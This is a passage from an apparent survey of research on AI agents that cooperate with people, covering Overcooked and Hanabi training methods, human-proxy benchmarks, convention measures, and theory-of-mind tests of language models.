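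Carroll and colleagues compared the agents trained with the clone to self-play agents and to agents from population-based training, in which several agents train together and altered copies of the best replace the worst. The self-play and population-trained agents did very well when paired with themselves. When paired with the human proxy, they struggled to earn as much as the clone did, while the clone-trained agents did much better.

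The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The clone-trained agents earned significantly more reward than the self-play agents (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agents (p < 0.01). They earned more than both in three kitchens, and about as much as the better of the two in the remaining kitchens.

Their advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the other agents' habits. In a cramped kitchen, for example, self-play agents always took the same route to deliver a soup, even when a person was standing in the way. People learned to keep clear, but the proxy could not learn during a game, so it made the self-play agents look worse than they were with people.

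The clone-trained agents were also more flexible. In a kitchen with two pots, self-play agents used only one and sometimes waited beside it while the person filled the other. Clone-trained agents used both. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually kept to one direction, while clone-trained agents often adapted to the person's route.

The clone may have helped mainly because it behaves more randomly than a self-play partner and so exposes the agent to more situations, rather than because it imitates people. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, because population-based training should also make agents more robust and had not solved the problem. But the agents in their population learned together, which tends to make agents play alike.

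### Many partners and no human data

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, created more variety by training the partners separately. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages. In the first, 32 agents learn in self-play from different random seeds, and the program saves copies of each one along the way. The researchers keep three copies: the untrained network, one that earns about half of its final reward, and the finished agent. In the second stage, a new agent learns to play well with all 96 copies:

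$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \frac{1}{96} \sum_{i=1}^{32} \sum_{c=1}^{3} J(\pi, \pi_{i,c})$$

Here $\pi_{i,c}$ is copy $c$ of partner $i$. Different seeds lead to different conventions, such as passing on the left or on the right, and the three copies represent different levels of skill. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

The less skilled copies mattered most. The table shows the average number of soups delivered in 540 steps with partners from outside the training population.

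| Training partners | With a clone of human play | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three copies | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Finished agents only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Finished agents with varied network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Varying the network designs helped only when the earlier copies were missing. Larger populations also helped, up to a point. With the clone, the average rose from 8.4 deliveries for four training partners to 10.6 for 32, but only to 10.8 for 128.

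Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with a changing sequence of agents. When paired with people, Fictitious Co-Play agents delivered more soups than self-play agents (t = 12.3), agents that had trained together as a population (t = 8.2), and agents trained with a clone (t = 7.8). The t value is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error, and all three differences were highly significant (p < 0.001). People also preferred Fictitious Co-Play to all three alternatives, although the preference over clone-trained agents was only just significant (p = 0.047).

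These results show that an agent can learn to cooperate with people in this game without any human data. They also make it more plausible that part of the clone's value in the 2019 study came from variety. They are weaker evidence that human data is inferior, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and used half of them to train the partner clone.

It is also unclear how much the agents learned about individual partners. Fictitious Co-Play agents used the two pots almost equally, as people do, and moved more than the other agents in most kitchens, which suggests fewer collisions. An agent could behave this way by working out what its partner intends, or by following habits that work with almost any partner.

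The partners in the Fictitious Co-Play population vary in skill and habits, but they all want the same thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with onions and tomatoes where a person wants to make only tomato soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent ignores this preference and adds onions, and the mixed soup is worth nothing. Strouse and colleagues had acknowledged that their agents would not infer people's preferences in general. An observer like ToMnet is trained on agents with different favourite objects, so its training at least rewards detecting a preference like this one.

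### Teams that score the same but don't feel the same

In Hanabi, learned agents had caught up with hand-written ones by 2021, at least in score. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that Other-Play averaged 15.8 points with members of a board-game club. The best rule-based agent had averaged 15 with people, and pairs of people on the website hanab.live averaged 17. These averages come from different groups of players, so they are only roughly comparable.

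*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared an Other-Play agent with SmartBot, the hand-written program that assumes its partner is also SmartBot. Each participant played one series of games with each agent, without knowing which was which. The researchers measured the score and how participants judged the team's performance, its teamwork and how understandable the agent was. They also measured how much participants trusted each agent and which one they preferred.

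Siu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in score between the learned agent and SmartBot, and people clearly preferred SmartBot. The researchers had expected the learned agent to score higher and be the more popular partner. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, participants found the learned agent unpredictable and untrustworthy, and felt negative about it even when the team scored well.

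Scores and ratings can differ because the score is for the whole team. If a person keeps stepping out of a stubborn chef's way, the pair may deliver just as many soups, but the person has done all the adapting. Hanabi scores also depend on the order of the deck, while players notice individual moves. Suppose Ben tells Ana that one of her cards is red, expecting her to play it, and she discards a different card. The discard may not lower the team's score if another copy of that card is still in the deck. But Ben can no longer count on Ana to understand his hints, and he has no way to ask her what she was thinking.

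Other studies have found similar differences. In Strouse and colleagues' experiment, clone-trained agents and agents trained together as a population delivered about the same number of soups, but people preferred the clone-trained ones (p = 0.003). In the 119-participant study *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), an adaptive agent achieved higher team scores than both comparison agents, but people rated it significantly more fluent and trustworthy than only one of them.

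*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), a larger Hanabi study with 241 participants, found that a human-AI team's score predicted people's preferences less well than several measures of the agent's play without people, including how varied its actions were and how well it cooperated with other agents. Off-belief agents were among those with the highest teamwork ratings. SmartBot and Other-Play received comparable ratings, which suggests that the strong preference for the hand-written SmartBot in 2021 may not hold for every group of players.

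Researchers are still working out how to measure these judgements. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) presents new questionnaires for this. In one of its studies, 94 people played two rounds of Hanabi with another person and two with each of two artificial agents, so the researchers could compare the agents with a human partner.

### A Hanabi challenge with stand-ins for people

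Experiments with people are expensive and hard to repeat exactly. For *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues therefore built human proxies that any research group can use to test an agent. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. The players follow the H-Group conventions, a published collection of strategies that players learn and combine in different ways.

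Clones trained on these games imitated people well in familiar situations but could not recover from unfamiliar ones. Two clones playing together scored zero in 11% to 18% of two-player games, and teams of three did so in 66% to 76%. The researchers then improved the clones through self-play, with a penalty for departing from human habits:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - \lambda)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{BC}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{HP}})$$

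Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, $\pi_{\text{BC}}$ is the clone and $\pi_{\text{HP}}$ is the proxy it turns into. The second term grows when the proxy gives a low probability to moves the clone would make, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. After this training, each of the four proxies scored zero in fewer than 0.4% of games with copies of itself.

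Dizdarević and colleagues tested whether the proxies still played like people by having them predict human moves in games left out of training. The two-player proxies gave the highest probability to the human's actual move 63% of the time, slightly less often than the clones did. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did, and had a similar amount of information about the cards they played.

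The researchers published only 3,079 of the games to encourage methods that learn from limited human data. They run the proxies on their own server and evaluate each registered agent once, over 1,000 games. An optional second test measures an agent's prediction loss on human moves in unpublished games.

| Two-player agent | Human games used | Mean score | Median score | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
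| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 |
| Trained with a clone | Published games | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 |
| Clone improved through self-play | Published games | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 |
| Clone alone | Published games | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 |

The best agent used no human data. This seems to be partly because the published games are too few for current methods. When the researchers trained an agent with a partner cloned from the full two-player dataset, which the challenge does not allow, it averaged 22.59. That agent also benefited because its training partner and the proxies learned from the same games.

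Fictitious Co-Play did much worse in Hanabi than in Overcooked, even though Dizdarević and colleagues used 144 partners. Strouse and colleagues had warned that complex games might need an unrealistically large population. Self-play agents can invent many hint codes, and a few dozen of them are unlikely to include the one that people use. Other-Play's median score of 19 and mean of 13.91 suggest that it often cooperated well but sometimes failed badly.

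The last column shows that good prediction and good cooperation don't always go together. The clone on its own predicted people's moves best but cooperated worst, while the agent trained with a clone predicted poorly but had the second-highest score. In Riemer and colleagues' terms, the clone has some literal theory of mind but very little functional theory of mind.

The researchers had no three-player off-belief agent to test. The highest three-player score, 14.62, came from the language model DeepSeek-R1, which played only 100 games. The improved clone averaged 14.03.

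### Measuring how much players read into a hint

An agent's score with a proxy doesn't show which conventions the agent shares with people. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima and two other researchers, 2026) introduced a more direct measure, and *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) used it to compare people with off-belief agents.

Whenever a player plays a card, a program calculates the probability that the card won't fit. It uses the literal content of all hints so far and the cards that the player can see, and ignores why the partner chose those hints. The convention gap is the difference between this prediction and what happened:

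$$\Delta = \text{average predicted failure rate} - \text{actual failure rate}$$

If five cards have predicted failure rates of 40%, 40%, 40%, 20% and 60%, the average is 40%. If only one fails, the actual rate is 20% and the gap is 20 percentage points. In the earlier example of Ana's code, Ben's newest card was equally likely to be a playable 1 or an unplayable 4, so the literal prediction is a 50% failure rate. If he plays it only after the hint that means "1", he never fails, and the gap for these plays is 50 points.

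Fukushima and Puphal analysed 9,017 plays by 155 people in 425 two-player games on hanab.live, after removing known bots. They compared the plays with five levels of off-belief agents, starting with level 1, which takes hints literally.

| Players | Convention gap, percentage points | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief level 1 | 1.57 | 21.09 |
| Off-belief level 5 | 21.68 | 24.16 |
| People | 26.16 | 18.52 |

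People rely on conventions more than any of the agents but score lower than even level 1. A team can have a large gap and still score low, because the gap only measures how far players' success with the cards they choose exceeds the literal prediction, and a team can lose points in many other ways. In the 1,858 two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues published, all of which ended with at least 13 points, people averaged about as many points as level 5 and had a gap of 27.62.

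The gap can be positive without a shared convention. A partner who tends to hint at playable cards makes those cards safer than the literal prediction implies, even if the hints have no agreed meaning. But the gap is close to zero for level 1 and rises with every level, as expected if it mainly reflects conventions.

The agents' conventions work only if the partner uses them too. When the level-5 agent played with a level-1 agent, it kept treating colour hints as signals to play. The cards it played right after such a hint failed 13.3% of the time, compared with about 1% when it played with itself. The pair averaged 19.33 points, less than two level-1 agents scored together. A person whose plays kept failing after colour hints would probably stop trusting the hints.

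### Hints that point to another card

Most of level 5's gap comes from the convention that a colour hint marks a card as playable. People use this convention about as successfully as the agents do. The largest differences appear when a player responds to a hint by playing a card the hint did not touch, which Fukushima and Puphal call indirect reference.

| What the partner has just done | Level 5, share of plays | Level 5, gap | People, share of plays | People, gap |
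|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a colour hint about the card | 40.4% | 40.3 | 29.0% | 40.9 |
| Gave a rank hint about the card | 24.3% | 11.9 | 24.5% | 20.1 |
| Gave a colour hint about a different card | 0.28% | 13.7 | 2.64% | 61.3 |
| Gave a rank hint about a different card | 0.19% | 10.3 | 1.33% | 41.1 |

In the 193 clearest cases, people played a never-hinted card right after a colour hint about another card. If the hints had carried only their literal meaning, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did, which matches the finesse.

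Indirect reference is rare, so it affects the totals less than these gaps might suggest. Multiplying each gap by its share of plays shows that indirect reference contributes about 2.2 of people's 26.16 points and less than 0.1 of level 5's 21.68. The difference between these contributions is still nearly half of the difference between the totals.

Training more levels may not close this gap. An off-belief agent interprets a hint as if the level below had chosen it, and level 1 has no reason to hint at one card to get another played. If a level does not use such hints, the next level has no examples of them to learn from. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that agents may need to treat a hint as a statement about the whole hand.

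Fukushima and Puphal stress that the players belong to a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so the results describe taught play and may not apply to people in general. Even players who had played together only once, and who rarely appear elsewhere in the data, had a gap of 22.1 points. They seem to have arrived with a shared system and did not need to work out each other's habits. Such players may apply the finesse as a rule, without reasoning about anyone's beliefs.

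### What clones of human play leave out

Rare conventions are hard for a clone to learn because it sees few examples of them. Fukushima and Puphal tested this by training one clone on 1,700 of the published human games and another on a similar number of games played by level-5 agents. They then paired each clone with a level-5 agent.

The human clone learned the common convention well. When it played its newest card right after a colour hint about that card, its gap was 59.9 points, slightly above level 5's 56.8. But for colour hints about a different card, its gap was −5.7, compared with 61.3 for people. The clone had learned that people sometimes play a newest card that no hint has touched, but it had not learned when they do this, and 95.5% of its own plays of this kind failed.

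A level-5 agent never gives hints that mean "play a different card", so this test gave the human clone little opportunity to use the finesse correctly. The clone of level 5, whose partner shared its conventions, kept most of them, and it did about as well as the literal prediction on unhinted newest cards. The partner alone therefore does not explain the human clone's failures.

These clones are much weaker than the proxies in the Hanabi challenge, which learned from many more games and then improved through self-play. Fukushima and Puphal did not test those proxies, and they found that clones of level-5 agents became more accurate with more data. If the proxies have lost indirect reference, learning it would not raise an agent's score in the challenge. Off-belief learning could then lead the table partly because it and the proxies both lack this convention. Dizdarević and colleagues' checks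 might not detect the loss, since a proxy can match people's average behaviour while getting a few per cent of plays wrong.

Proxies also leave out how people change. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that their proxies can respond to unexpected moves within a game, because the networks take the game's history into account. But a proxy starts every game with the same weights, so it can't learn a partner's habits from one game to the next, the way the two games testers learned the habits of the capture-the-flag agents. It also can't report that it has stopped trusting its partner. Dizdarević and colleagues write that the ultimate validation would be to have people play with the proxies and compare that experience to playing with other people.

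## How language models do on the same problems

Unlike an agent trained to imitate human Hanabi players, which learns from recorded moves, a language model learns mostly from text. That text includes much writing about why people do things, and even psychologists' accounts of the Sally-Anne test. Researchers therefore began by giving language models short false-belief stories and asking questions about the characters.

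### Early successes and altered stories

In their 2025 review of these tests, Hu and colleagues recount how the debate began. Michal Kosinski compared 11 models with children on two kinds of story, one resembling the Sally-Anne test and the other about a character who sees a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models without anyone intending it, or the classic tests don't measure it. Strachan and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 matched or exceeded people on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection.

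Tomer Ullman, who also co-wrote the review, showed in 2023 that small changes to such stories could make a model fail. One change was to an object's material. If the bag is transparent, for instance, its label no longer misleads anyone who looks at it, so the right answer changes.

In their review, Hu and colleagues argue that both sides can be right because they mean different things by theory of mind. The successes show that a model's answers match people's, while the failures suggest that it reaches those answers in a different way. Hu and colleagues also warn that companies may train their models on published test questions, which raises scores without changing how the models work, and that a deliberately tricky story may test general reasoning more than understanding of other minds.

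### Patterns that people don't notice

Researchers usually check that people can answer a benchmark's questions. Soubki and Rambow (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*, argue that they should also check for patterns that only a machine would exploit. Fewer than half of the 16 studies they reviewed made this second check, and every study that found a model outperforming people had skipped it. Four of the 16 had no human scores, so Soubki and Rambow had to guess whether the models in those studies had done better than people.

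They then trained three small language models, with 110 to 248 million parameters each, on four of the benchmarks. Language models had reportedly done very well on only two of the four.

| Benchmark | Earlier results for language models | Average accuracy of the small trained models |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM | Very strong | 97–100% |
| BigToM | Very strong | 93–97% |
| FANToM | Weak | 49–66% |
| Common-ToM | Moderate | 61% |

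The ranges cover different types of question. Soubki and Rambow infer that SimpleToM and BigToM are either much easier than the other benchmarks or contain patterns that give away the answers. A high score on them is therefore weak evidence of theory of mind, as was ToMnet's perfect score on some AGENT trials in which the obstacles alone predicted the agent's choice. However, a large model that never trained on these benchmarks may not use the same patterns.

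A model that is asked about beliefs also doesn't need to work out for itself that beliefs matter. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, divide theory of mind into two steps: deciding whether and how deeply to model another agent, and then making the right inference. They asked models how many levels of nested belief each question in two benchmarks required. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at this, so its mistakes on such questions must come mainly from the second step. In ordinary conversation, a model has to take the first step without being prompted. For example, an assistant that sends a revised timetable to a colleague who has been on leave has to notice that the colleague doesn't know about the change.

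Wagner and colleagues call for tests in which the model takes part. Only one of the 16 benchmarks that Soubki and Rambow reviewed was a test of this kind. EnactToM, the 2026 benchmark that also tests whether models can coordinate, is a more recent example.

### Reasoning models and the flower on the chest

Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which they train by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before answering. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested four of them: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and xAI's Grok-3-mini. It also tested Claude with its reasoning turned off. Because Ullman's stories might have been in the models' training data, the researchers wrote new ones based on seven of his alterations, with two questions for each.

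A response earned full marks if both the answer and the explanation were right, and half marks if it came close or the model corrected itself. The table shows the average scores.

| Model | Sally-Anne stories | Five of the alterations | The two hardest alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude with reasoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude without reasoning | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
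| Grok-3-mini | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

Grok-3-mini made the only mistake on the Sally-Anne stories. It mixed up what two characters knew when asked what one believed about the other's belief.

Reasoning clearly helped Claude with the first five alterations. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer and pointed out that Jake had put the toys there. De Haan and colleagues take such cases as evidence that reasoning makes a model more likely to reach an answer it could already produce, rather than giving it a new kind of theory of mind. Ten questions are too few to measure precisely how much reasoning helped.

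In one of the remaining failures, the story has Adu leave a flower on a chest and go to school. Lin then moves it to a suitcase and goes out. The flower is apparently lying in the open, so Adu should see it when he comes home. Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest.

An observer that always predicts that the agent will go back to the object's old place would pass the standard Sally-Anne test, but it would have failed ToMnet's test, which included swaps that the agent could see. de Haan and colleagues think the models fail because they can't picture the scene. Claude may also have matched the story to a familiar type without checking for differences. A further version of the story could state that Adu sees the flower on the suitcase as he enters. If the models then answered correctly, the step they had missed would be working out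 what Adu can see.

### Predicting an action and explaining it

The Bayesian models of Baker and colleagues use one planner both to predict actions and to infer the beliefs and desires behind them. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model's predictions of actions are similarly consistent with its inferences about beliefs and desires, even if its answers differ from a person's.

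Researchers wrote stories about a character who stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The character likes at least one of the fruits and has a belief about what each container holds, which may be false. The researchers asked GPT-4o about all 243 combinations of beliefs (9), desires (3) and actual contents (9). They compared its predictions with those of a rule-based model that combines beliefs, desires and the effort of walking, and with those of simpler models that leave out one or more of these. GPT-4o's predictions matched the full model's most closely. The test was easy in one respect, because the full model predicts that the character will open the nearby box in 85% of cases.

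The researchers then rewrote every case as a choice between films at a foreign festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and genres replace the fruits. A system that applies the same principles to both settings should give matching answers. GPT-4o's predicted actions in the two settings correlated at only 0.48. When it inferred mental states from actions, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs, 0.18 for desires, and 0.39 when it had to infer both together.

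The two settings may not be perfectly equivalent, since an 85-minute wait at a film festival might bother someone less than walking across a room for fruit, or more. The last experiment avoids this problem by comparing GPT-4o's answers within one setting. If $m$ is the mental state to infer, $a$ the action and $n$ the other mental states, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(m \mid a, n) \propto P(a, n \mid m)\, P(m)$$

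In an invented example, a character dislikes oranges and believes that the basket contains apples. A model predicts that he will cross the room with probability 0.9 if he thinks the box holds only oranges, and 0.1 if he thinks it holds only apples or both fruits. If the three beliefs are equally likely beforehand and the model is then told that he crossed the room, it should assign a probability of 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82, to his having thought the box held only oranges. GPT-4o's direct answers did not match the inferences that followed from its own predictions.

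Muchovej and colleagues also used a more forgiving measure that doesn't assume Bayesian reasoning. They checked whether GPT-4o, given the mental state it had inferred from an action, would predict that same action. It did not do so consistently in either setting. They conclude that GPT-4o's social skill does not come from a single causal model of how minds produce behaviour.

Self Other-Modeling, the method of Raileanu and colleagues, has some of this consistency built in, because an agent infers its partner's goal with the same network that chooses its own actions, whereas a language model has to learn it. The researchers who tested GPT-4o queried a May 2024 version in November 2024, so we can't infer from their result whether current reasoning models are more consistent. They expect other language models to perform similarly, but they tested only one.

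### Hanabi without practice

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* tested 17 language models on Hanabi. Copies of one model filled every seat. Each model played ten games with each team size from two to five, for a total of 40 games, using the same shuffled decks as the other models. The researchers wrote three kinds of prompt:

- Watson describes the current state of the game, including what hints have directly told each player about their cards.
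- Sherlock adds a list of what each card could still be, along with strategy advice and instructions to calculate probabilities.
- Mycroft leaves out that list and most of what the other players know. The model has to work these out and write notes for its next turn.

With the Watson prompt, reasoning models generally averaged more than 13 of 25 points and non-reasoning models less than 10. The Sherlock prompt raised the scores of most reasoning models, by an average of 2.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini but 0.6 for o4-mini. It lowered the scores of nearly all the non-reasoning models, by about four points for Grok-3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best reasoning models averaged 15 to 18 points, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced people and more than 23 for the best specialist agents.

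Even these scores come from a more lenient rule than earlier Hanabi research used. If a team loses its third life with 16 points on the table, *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* gives it 16, whereas Bard and colleagues would give it zero. The difference probably affects some models more than others, since Gemini 2.5 Pro played aggressively until it had lost two lives and sometimes lost the third, while Grok-3-mini consistently protected its lives. However, developers have since released stronger models than those in the study, so 18 points is not necessarily the limit of what language models can do.

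Scores also depend heavily on the testing procedure. In two-player games, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 6 points on an earlier benchmark, SPIN-Bench, but 14.2 in the new study with a simple prompt.

Most of the language models' low scores must come from something more basic than a poor understanding of their partners, because a level-1 off-belief agent infers nothing from its partner's choices and still averages almost 21 points with two players. One likely problem is keeping track of the game. With the Mycroft prompt, o3 scored about 1.2 points lower on average than with Sherlock, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored about 3.7 points lower. Models also did not always use the right information when they had it. When the researchers removed the list of possible cards from SPIN-Bench's prompt, Grok-3-mini's average on one five-player deck rose slightly, from 14.5 to 15.4.

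### Mixed teams that don't fall apart

In the same study, the researchers replaced one o4-mini player with Grok-3-mini, using the Mycroft prompt. Teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3 points, and teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9. The mixed teams scored in between, and the one stronger player added about 1.7 points. By contrast, SAD, an earlier agent, averaged 23.97 with itself and 2.52 with agents from other training runs.

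The result covers a single pair of models, and *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* calls it preliminary. It has at least two possible explanations. The models may share conventions learned from human writing, such as hinting at a card because it is playable. Or, like level-1 off-belief agents, they may hardly use conventions and so have little to misunderstand.

The convention gap, which indicates how much players rely on more than the literal meaning of hints, could help distinguish these explanations. Others could calculate it from the 1,520 games by language models that the researchers have published. A gap near zero would suggest literal play. A large gap that persists in mixed teams would suggest that different models infer the same extra meaning from a hint.

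### Hints for a friend and not for an eavesdropper

Hanabi requires models to track many cards, which makes it hard to isolate theory of mind. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts a board game based on word associations, which should be easier for language models.

Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane. Each turn, Alice receives a code of three different digits and gives a hint for the keyword each digit refers to. For 2-3-4 she might say "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob and Eve both hear the hints and try to guess the code, but Eve doesn't know the keywords. Everyone then sees the code, so Eve learns that "Zeus" went with the third keyword. If Alice later uses "lightning" for the same keyword, Eve will probably guess the connection. Alice and Bob lose if Bob misreads two codes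 or Eve guesses two, and win if they last eight turns.

Alice therefore needs to consider what Bob knows that Eve doesn't. Bob can do better if he also considers what Alice expects Eve to guess, because he can then work out which hints Alice would have avoided.

For comparison, Lupu and colleagues built simple players from word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers that are close together for words used in similar contexts. Alice picks a hint from the $K$ words closest to the keyword, and Bob chooses the keyword closest to each hint. When both use the same embedding, a large $K$ makes them very hard to beat, because Alice can choose obscure hints that Bob still understands. The obscure hints fail when the two use different embeddings. For example, "oil" is the 50th closest word to "fire" in one embedding but isn't among the first 1,000 in the other. With $K$ above 128, most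 games played by such pairs end in misunderstandings.

With a smaller $K$ of 16, the two kinds of embedding player worked well together and outperformed every team of language models in the main comparison. The language models did not do noticeably better when paired with copies of themselves, which agrees with the Hanabi result.

The researchers also recorded ten games played by pairs of people and replayed them with an artificial Bob, keeping the human hints and Eve's guesses. Each game can contain at most two misread codes, so the worst possible total is 20.

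| Who interprets the human hints | Misread codes in ten games | Games won | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original human partner | 11 | 40% | 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 with reasoning | 12.7 | 17% | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 3% | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.7 | 7% | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 20 | 0% | 3.0 |
| Word2Vec embedding player | 20 | 0% | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B with extra training on theory-of-mind questions | 20 | 0% | 2.5 |

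Claude came close to the human players, though ten games are too few for a precise comparison. The replay also disadvantages the artificial players, because Alice chose her later hints after seeing how her human partner had interpreted the earlier ones.

### When Alice forgets what Eve doesn't know

In a second experiment, Lupu and colleagues asked models playing Alice to predict Eve's guess after giving their hints. Every model except Llama 3.1-70B predicted that Eve would get the code right on almost every turn, but she did so on about 52% of turns. They made this prediction even on the first turn, when Eve had no earlier hints to learn from and a one-in-24 chance of guessing correctly. Reminding them that Eve did not know the keywords did not help.

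These models failed to separate their own knowledge from Eve's, like a child who expects Sally to look in Anne's box. They also failed to act on their predictions. Alice predicted that Eve would understand her hints but didn't choose different ones.

Another test copies an experiment in which children learn that a sweet box contains pencils, then say what they had thought was inside or what another child would think. A model playing Eve first guesses the four keywords. In separate prompts, it is given the real keywords and asked what it had thought they were, or what a second eavesdropper would think they were. Most models answered correctly that an eavesdropper would not have known the keywords, but no model reproduced its own earlier guess more than 10% of the time.

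The second result seems less damaging. A child in the original experiment can remember thinking that the box held sweets, whereas the model's new prompt contains no record of its guess, so it must reconstruct all four words. The perspective-taking failure is more serious because Alice only needs to realise that Eve lacks information. Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's o1, both reasoning models, did worse than the older Llama 3.1-70B at estimating how often Eve would succeed. de Haan and colleagues found that reasoning helps with altered stories, but it did not ensure that these models considered what another player could know. The models in this benchmark date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

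### What text supplies and what interaction supplies

Language models' ability to play these games is the best evidence of what training on text provides. ACHA took 20 billion turns to learn two-player Hanabi, starting with no prior information about what hints were for. Reasoning models given a description of the game average more than half the maximum score. They also lose fewer points than specialist agents when the number of players increases.

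Text also carries human associations, which help a model understand people's hints. But learning from text is not enough by itself. Both word embeddings came from large collections of human writing, and the players using them misread hints twice in every game. Claude did much better, but it is a far larger model and its developers trained it further, so the Decrypto results can't show which of these differences mattered.

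Many people suspect that text explaining behaviour, such as novels and advice columns, gives language models a broad prior about what people want and believe. This is plausible but hard to measure, because researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without such text. Extra training on questions about mental states did not help Llama 3.1-8B in Decrypto, and may have hurt it. This result comes from only one small model, but it suggests that training a model to answer questions about beliefs doesn't automatically make it better at taking beliefs into account.

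Interaction gives a model a response to its own actions, which a passage of text can't do. If a Hanabi agent's partner misreads a hint during training, the team loses points and the agent's policy changes. Similar practice would probably teach a model playing Alice to stop choosing hints that give away the code. The high scores of agents trained through self-play are consistent with this, but those agents also had far more practice at Hanabi, so their advantage may come from familiarity with the game as well as from feedback from a partner. A fairer experiment would give two copies of a language model the same amount of Hanabi experience, one from recorded games and the other from playing. Interaction also teaches an agent only about the partners it trains with, as SAD's cross-play score shows.

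Current language models don't belong entirely on the text side of this comparison, because after pretraining, developers train them further on example conversations and human ratings, and train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers. Ratings are feedback from people, but a rater who compares two answers doesn't have to act on either, as a partner would. Hu and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which models trained to follow instructions outperformed children aged 7 to 10 on several tests. The study suggested that rewarding cooperative communication might encourage aspects of theory of mind. Comparing Claude with and without reasoning can't test this idea, because both versions had the same training.

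The most useful missing measurement is how well a model predicts a real person's response to something the model does. Jiang and Wang checked every experiment in 25 papers on language models and found none that scored such a prediction for an action the system or experimenter had chosen. They propose a negotiation experiment to fill the gap. At a fixed point in the conversation, the assistant sends one of two prepared messages, a concession or a justification of its existing offer, and a coin toss decides which. Before the toss, the model gives the probability $\hat p$ that the person will accept after each message. If $Y$ is 1 when the person accepts and 0 otherwise, the error is

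$$(\hat p - Y)^2$$

A prediction of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04 if the person accepts and 0.64 if they don't. The model has to beat two simpler predictors, one given the conversation but not the message, and one given only how often each message usually works. This would show whether it can predict how a particular message will affect a particular person. Running the experiment on a language model before and after it practised negotiating with people would directly measure what it had learned about them.

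## Interactive training and observer networks since language models

Researchers still train agents through play and build observer networks, but many now combine these methods with language models. Some newer systems apply an earlier algorithm or network design to new inputs. Others resemble the earlier work only in having a similar aim or using the same games.

### Conventions from a written instruction

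Hanabi agents from separate self-play runs adopt incompatible hint codes because different codes can score equally well. Instructed RL, which Hengyuan Hu and Dorsa Sadigh introduced in 2023, lets a person guide this choice in words. According to *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, the person specifies the kind of strategy they expect, and a pretrained language model turns this into a prior policy, an initial preference among actions. A smaller agent then uses reinforcement learning to find a strategy that agrees with this preference.

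Suppose a colour hint could mean "play this card" or "discard this card", and both codes would earn the same score. If the instruction is to play any card the partner hints at, the prior favours the first code in every training run. Other-Play avoids such arbitrary choices, whereas an instruction makes one that a human partner can know in advance. The language model doesn't have to be good at Hanabi, because the smaller agent learns to play through reinforcement learning.

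### An agent that reads the game as text

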